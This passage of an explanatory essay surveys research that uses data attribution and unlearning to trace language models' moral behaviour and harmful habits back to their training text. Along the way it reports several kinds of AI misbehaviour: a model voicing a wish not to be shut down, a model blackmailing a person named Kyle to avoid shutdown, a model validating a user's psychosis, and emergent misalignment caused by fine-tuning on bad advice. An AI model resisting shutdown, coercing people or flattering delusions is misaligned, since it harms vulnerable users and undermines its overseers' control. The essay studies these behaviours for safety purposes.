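The curvature matters because the rest of the training data limits how far the parameters move in steep directions. Ignoring curvature would give results of −10 and +6, making the second document look far more harmful relative to the first. Researchers usually reverse the sign of reported scores so that a positive score means the document supports the answer.

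### Approximations for large models

For a model with 7 billion parameters, *H* would have 49 quintillion entries. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used a compressed estimate of it called EK-FAC, which treats the network's layers as independent and covers only some of the parameters in each. They also needed a gradient for every document, and ranking a whole corpus for a single answer takes about as much computation as pretraining, so they sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each.

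Two of their other simplifications matter more for ethics. They computed the document gradients on the base model and the answer gradients on its fine-tuned version, and ignored the fine-tuning data. A study of moral conduct that did the same would leave out the stage in which developers do most of a model's moral training. The formula also scores the probability the model assigns to one particular piece of text, which is different from whether the model tends to act well.

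The method can still produce informative results. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) describes applying it to models with up to 52 billion parameters. One test traced an answer in which the model expressed a wish not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages only shared phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing". For the largest model, they were about survival instinct and AIs with humanlike emotions. This fits the suspicion that models learn from fiction how an AI behaves under threat. However, the test examined only a statement, not an action, and the account reports no retraining without those passages to check whether the model would stop expressing the wish.

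### Worked procedures in mathematics

To study how models learn to reason, Ruis and colleagues gave two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line or solving a linear equation.

For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, it appeared there twice for the smaller model and never for the larger, even though some of the answers were elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents for these questions tended to show how to do the calculation. One contained a JavaScript function that finds the equation of a line from two points. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others, even when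 the numbers differed.

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models apply procedures learned from worked examples, and that developers may do better to collect varied demonstrations than to cover every case. The idea is attractive for moral text because an account of who loses what when a clerk leaks a file also demonstrates a procedure, which a model might apply to a different leak.

That remains a conjecture. The influence carried over only between questions of the same type, so documents that helped with slopes generally did not help with linear equations. A model in the blackmail scenario would have to apply what it learned about one kind of wrongdoing to another. Slopes also have a fixed method and one right answer, while tracing harm takes judgement about what is likely to happen and whose interests count. Even a model that can trace consequences may still choose the harmful act, a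 problem that doesn't arise with slopes because the model has no reason to report a false one. The closest support from moral or rule-following text is Baines and colleagues' finding that worked cases taught the shipping charter better than descriptions, but those cases were about tie-breaks.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traces moral answers with a simpler method, which searches the training data for phrases that also appear in the model's answers. It studied OLMo 2 32B, whose training text is public. For 26,382 answers to moral questions in English, 96.4% of the matching documents came from pretraining, 0.8% from midtraining and 2.8% from post-training. These percentages are weak evidence of where the moral reasoning came from, because pretraining supplies nearly all of the text and would dominate the matches for any subject.

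Only about 3.1% of the tokens in the answers fell within passages that matched the training text, and correct and incorrect judgements overlapped with it about equally. The model was evidently not copying moral verdicts from that text. But matching words can't show that a document caused a judgement, and it would miss a story that influenced the model's answers without sharing their wording.

### Social and scientific reasoning in one corpus

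Scores for single documents are noisy, so Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues averaged them over regions of a corpus in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (2026). They sorted web text from the pretraining data of OLMo 3 7B into 576 regions, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, such as "social life, question-and-answer forum". They estimated how strongly each region supported performance on four multiple-choice tests. SocialIQA tests reasoning about everyday social situations, and ARC-Challenge tests scientific reasoning. The other two test knowledge of the social sciences and of science and technology.

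SocialIQA drew on different regions from the other three tests. Across the 576 regions, its scores correlated at no more than 0.22 with those of any other test, while the other three correlated with each other at 0.76 to 0.86. Literature and text about social life supported SocialIQA, while manuals and other documentation supported the other three. The strongest region for SocialIQA was literature in the format of customer support. These texts average 245 words and contain a lot of dialogue and many uses of "I" and "you".

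The researchers then tested whether the model depended on the documents with the highest scores. They used unlearning, which is further training that makes a model lose what it learned from chosen text. For each topic, they compared unlearning the most influential documents with unlearning random documents on the same topic. A summary of the study, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), gives the median difference over 72 such pairs:

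| Test | Extra accuracy lost by unlearning the influential documents |
|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 points |
| Science and technology knowledge | 0.20 points |
| Social science knowledge | 0.17 points |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 points |

Only the result for SocialIQA is clear. For scientific reasoning, unlearning random documents did slightly more damage, so the test supports only the social half of the contrast between social and scientific reasoning.

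The moral results are weaker still. Matlin and colleagues also ran the attribution on several moral tests, but without unlearning. On most of ETHICS, the benchmark of everyday judgements that Singh used, the model was right only 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and it did worse than guessing on the questions about justice. The model therefore had little ability to trace. By one measure, the top region for ETHICS was adult content in the format of customer support, and the top region for a test based on fables was spam about software development, neither of which has an obvious connection to right and wrong.

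Attribution can also underrate text that affects a model's performance. In a further experiment, unlearning text about social life lowered the model's accuracy on questions about hints, social blunders and what people really mean by 12 to 24 points, depending on the scoring method. Unlearning scientific text had almost no effect. Attribution had ranked social life only in the middle of the 24 topics. A low ranking for text about consequences would therefore be weak evidence that the text had no effect.

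### Habits that filtering did not remove

Two projects published in July 2026 applied attribution to the later training of OLMo 3 7B. One project measured the model's values after each stage, using 43,960 requests that each involved an implicit choice between two values. The values changed most during supervised fine-tuning on ordinary assistant conversations and during preference training, and least during reinforcement learning, which rewarded only answers that a program could check. Fine-tuning made the model more cautious about harmful requests, and preference training partly reversed this.

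One fault that appeared after preference training was a readiness to validate a user's psychosis. Attribution gave the highest score to a training example that favoured going along with a request, and the lowest to one that favoured refusing. Some example always scores highest and another lowest, even when no single example is responsible for the behaviour, so the top example may only appear to explain the fault. The scores did not show why examples that favoured going along had more influence than those that favoured refusing.

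The researchers also tried to predict how the model's values would change from the training data alone. Their predictions were better than chance, but they call the results somewhat inconclusive, and much of the success came from predicting whether the model would refuse more or less often. When they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a preference dataset, the model's values changed more, and towards caution. Both versions contained the same answers, so the effect of the data depended on what the model had already learned.

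The other project tested whether removing the documents behind a behaviour would remove the behaviour. Its steps were:

1. The researchers fine-tuned the midtrained OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 example conversations.
2. They chose behaviours that became more common, such as telling users that their feelings are valid, presenting both sides of an issue, using bold text and refusing requests.
3. They ranked all the examples by their estimated contribution to each behaviour, using EK-FAC, two methods based on activations, and a language model that read each example.
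4. They removed the top 10% or 25%, fine-tuned again, and compared the result with removing the same number at random.

Removing the top-ranked examples usually worked no better than removing random ones, whatever the method. Refusal was the main exception. Training only on programming examples also produced many of the same behaviours. Even removing bold formatting from the training text did not make the model use less bold. However, a reader who quickly reran that test reported that removing it from the right examples helped.

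The researchers' best explanation is that the model learned most of these habits from assistant-like text in midtraining rather than from fine-tuning, and that almost any fine-tuning was enough to make it act as that assistant. Consistent with this, narrow fine-tuning reproduced the habits less fully in a model that had skipped midtraining. The explanation also fits the idea behind including moral text in midtraining, that earlier documents can shape a character that later conversations bring out. But if good conduct comes from such a character, it may never be possible to trace it to a few decisive stories.

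Whole documents may also be too large a unit. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Coalson and colleagues on toxicity in small models. Removing the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%, while removing half of all documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Penalising the most toxic clusters of words during pretraining, about 2% of the tokens, cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 with little loss of fluency.

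### Where attribution does find harmful examples

Before its main experiment, the filtering project tested its methods on emergent misalignment. It mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

| How they chose the examples to remove | Harmful examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
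| None removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Shift in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Classifier on activations | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 5,837 | 0.0% |

Every method beat random removal, so faulty methods alone do not explain the failure on ordinary habits. Here a known set of examples caused the behaviour, and the harm was visible in the text. This also explains why a language model that just read the examples did best, while influence functions, the most elaborate method, did only slightly better than chance.

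Influence functions favour documents that share words with the answer, which is a particular weakness for moral questions. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a fine-tuned model that answered a question about revenge by recommending an illegal weapon. The answer also mentioned identity verification and freedom of speech. Ordinary influence functions linked the answer to training text about legal terms, tax relief and food.

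To avoid this, they replaced the test answer with a concept. They took a direction **v** in the model's activations that represents a trait such as malice, and used the dot product **v** · *a*(*x*) to measure how strongly the activations *a*(*x*) on a test input *x* point along it. They then replaced ∇*L*(*q*) in the influence formula with the gradient of this dot product. For the same answer, the new method pointed to text about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, nearly all of it from the harmful half of the data.

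Kowal and colleagues then removed the highest-scoring examples from four datasets that cause emergent misalignment and retrained the models. Filtering by concept influence reduced malice more reliably than filtering by ordinary influence functions. A shortcut that compares each example's activations with **v**, without using gradients, was about 20 times faster. It worked well when the harmful examples resembled the test, but sometimes failed completely when they did not, as with mistakes in school mathematics. Text about an embezzler's victims is similarly far from an agent deciding whether to leak a file, so the slower method would probably be safer there.

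Half of the examples in those datasets were harmless, so the methods could succeed by separating good examples from bad. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice and asked which ones most damaged its behaviour on other subjects.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
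| None, or a random 20% | About 45% |
| The most influential 20% | About 40% |
| The least influential 20% | Almost 55% |

Across 12 random seeds for each kind of filtering, the effect was real but modest, and removing a fifth of the bad advice left most of the misalignment in place. A random 5% of the examples was enough to produce the misalignment in full. A classifier that rates harmfulness was less useful here than influence scores, because every example was harmful.

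The rankings also differed between models. Paulo and colleagues ranked the same examples for different models and found correlations mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 for advice about cars, while some for career and educational advice were negative. Two training runs of the same model gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. The influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but filtering by those qualities worked less well than filtering by influence, and the researchers couldn't convincingly explain what made an example influential. If the same is true of good examples, a list of the most effective moral stories for one model might not be much use for another, and it wouldn't explain why those stories worked.

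### Moral distinctions before post-training

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked inside seven base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the assistant version of each, to see when moral concepts appear. They looked for directions in the activations that represent care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, which some psychologists regard as the foundations of human morality. They built these directions from short scenarios and tested them on online comments that people had labelled.

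All seven base models distinguished all five foundations, though often weakly. Post-training changed these existing distinctions differently in each model family. It made care more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B and made all five foundations less distinct in Qwen2.5 7B. Pushing a model's activations along one of the directions changed its answers to a moral questionnaire in the expected way in 68 of 70 cases. The directions therefore affect what a model says about morality, but the experiment did not test its behaviour.

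*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) followed OLMo 3 7B through 25 points in its training, using a small set of moral directions built from three datasets, including *Moral Stories*. The directions' similarity to their final pretrained version, where 1 means identical, was 0.869 after 1,000 training steps and 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees, and preference training and reinforcement learning barely moved them further.

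Refusal developed differently, because post-training created most of the direction that separates refused requests from accepted ones. That direction had a similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest counterpart in the base model. This is consistent with the filtering project, in which refusal was the main behaviour that researchers could remove by filtering the fine-tuning data. Developers may be able to trace a refusal to particular examples more easily than they can trace a model's general sense of right and wrong.

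How early a moral concept appears in training depends on how demanding the test is. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) studies a 1-billion-parameter model from the same developer. After 1,000 steps, the model's activations separated sentences that differed in a single loaded word, such as "betrayed" in place of "greeted". Separating sentences whose moral meaning depended on several words together took about 5,000 steps, and accuracy levelled off at about 77%, versus about 97% for single words. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that a model can detect that a text is about morality without distinguishing care from fairness.

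Ordinary web text therefore already teaches models to recognise moral subjects and to tell some of them apart. None of these studies looked for a link between an act and the person it affects, which text about consequences would be meant to strengthen. A model may also have the relevant concept and still act against it, as Claude did when it blackmailed Kyle.

### Applying attribution to text about consequences

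Attribution would be most useful where a developer knows what kinds of text went into a model. Suppose the corpus contained equal numbers of three kinds of episode: those that described only an act, those that also gave a principle, and those that traced the act's consequences. The developer could compare the average influence of each kind on cases in which the model refused to leak a file. Concept influence would suit this better than ordinary influence functions, which might favour any episode that mentions files. For the concept, the developer could use a direction that represents concern for the person harmed, if the model has one.

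Existing corpora make it harder to trace ethical behaviour back to reasoning about consequences. The 576 regions in Matlin and colleagues' study separate text by topic and format, so a novel that shows how a crime affects its victims falls in the same region as one that doesn't. Researchers would have to label the documents by the kind of reasoning they contain, then check that a difference in scores did not come from length or style.

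The choice of test answer would also affect the result. An agent in a goal conflict may write a long plan before it acts, most of it about email and company business. A score for the whole plan could mainly reflect where the model learned to write about office work. The developer would do better to score the point where the model chooses between threatening Kyle and accepting the shutdown, and to include runs where it chose wrongly.

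Even a reliable score would measure only the effect that text has already had on a model. Matlin and colleagues point out that text which helped to form an ability may add little once the model has it, while text that did nothing early on may become useful later. A high score for stories about consequences would therefore not show that a model needs more of them, and a low score could mean that the stories are useless, that the model had already learned the same thing from other text, or that they came too early for it to learn from them. Unlearning can't settle this either, because the model may recover the lost behaviour from other things it knows, and the procedure can damage related knowledge.

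The only direct check is to change the text and train again, as Tice and colleagues did with documents about AIs. This may not take more compute than attribution and unlearning. Matlin and colleagues used about 37,000 hours on H200 chips to sort, attribute and unlearn text for a 7-billion-parameter model. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took just over half as many hours on the older H100, for a model of nearly the same size but with far less training text than OLMo 3. For a developer who already knows which kind of text to test, pretraining one small model with it and one without could take less compute than attribution and unlearning, and be more conclusive.
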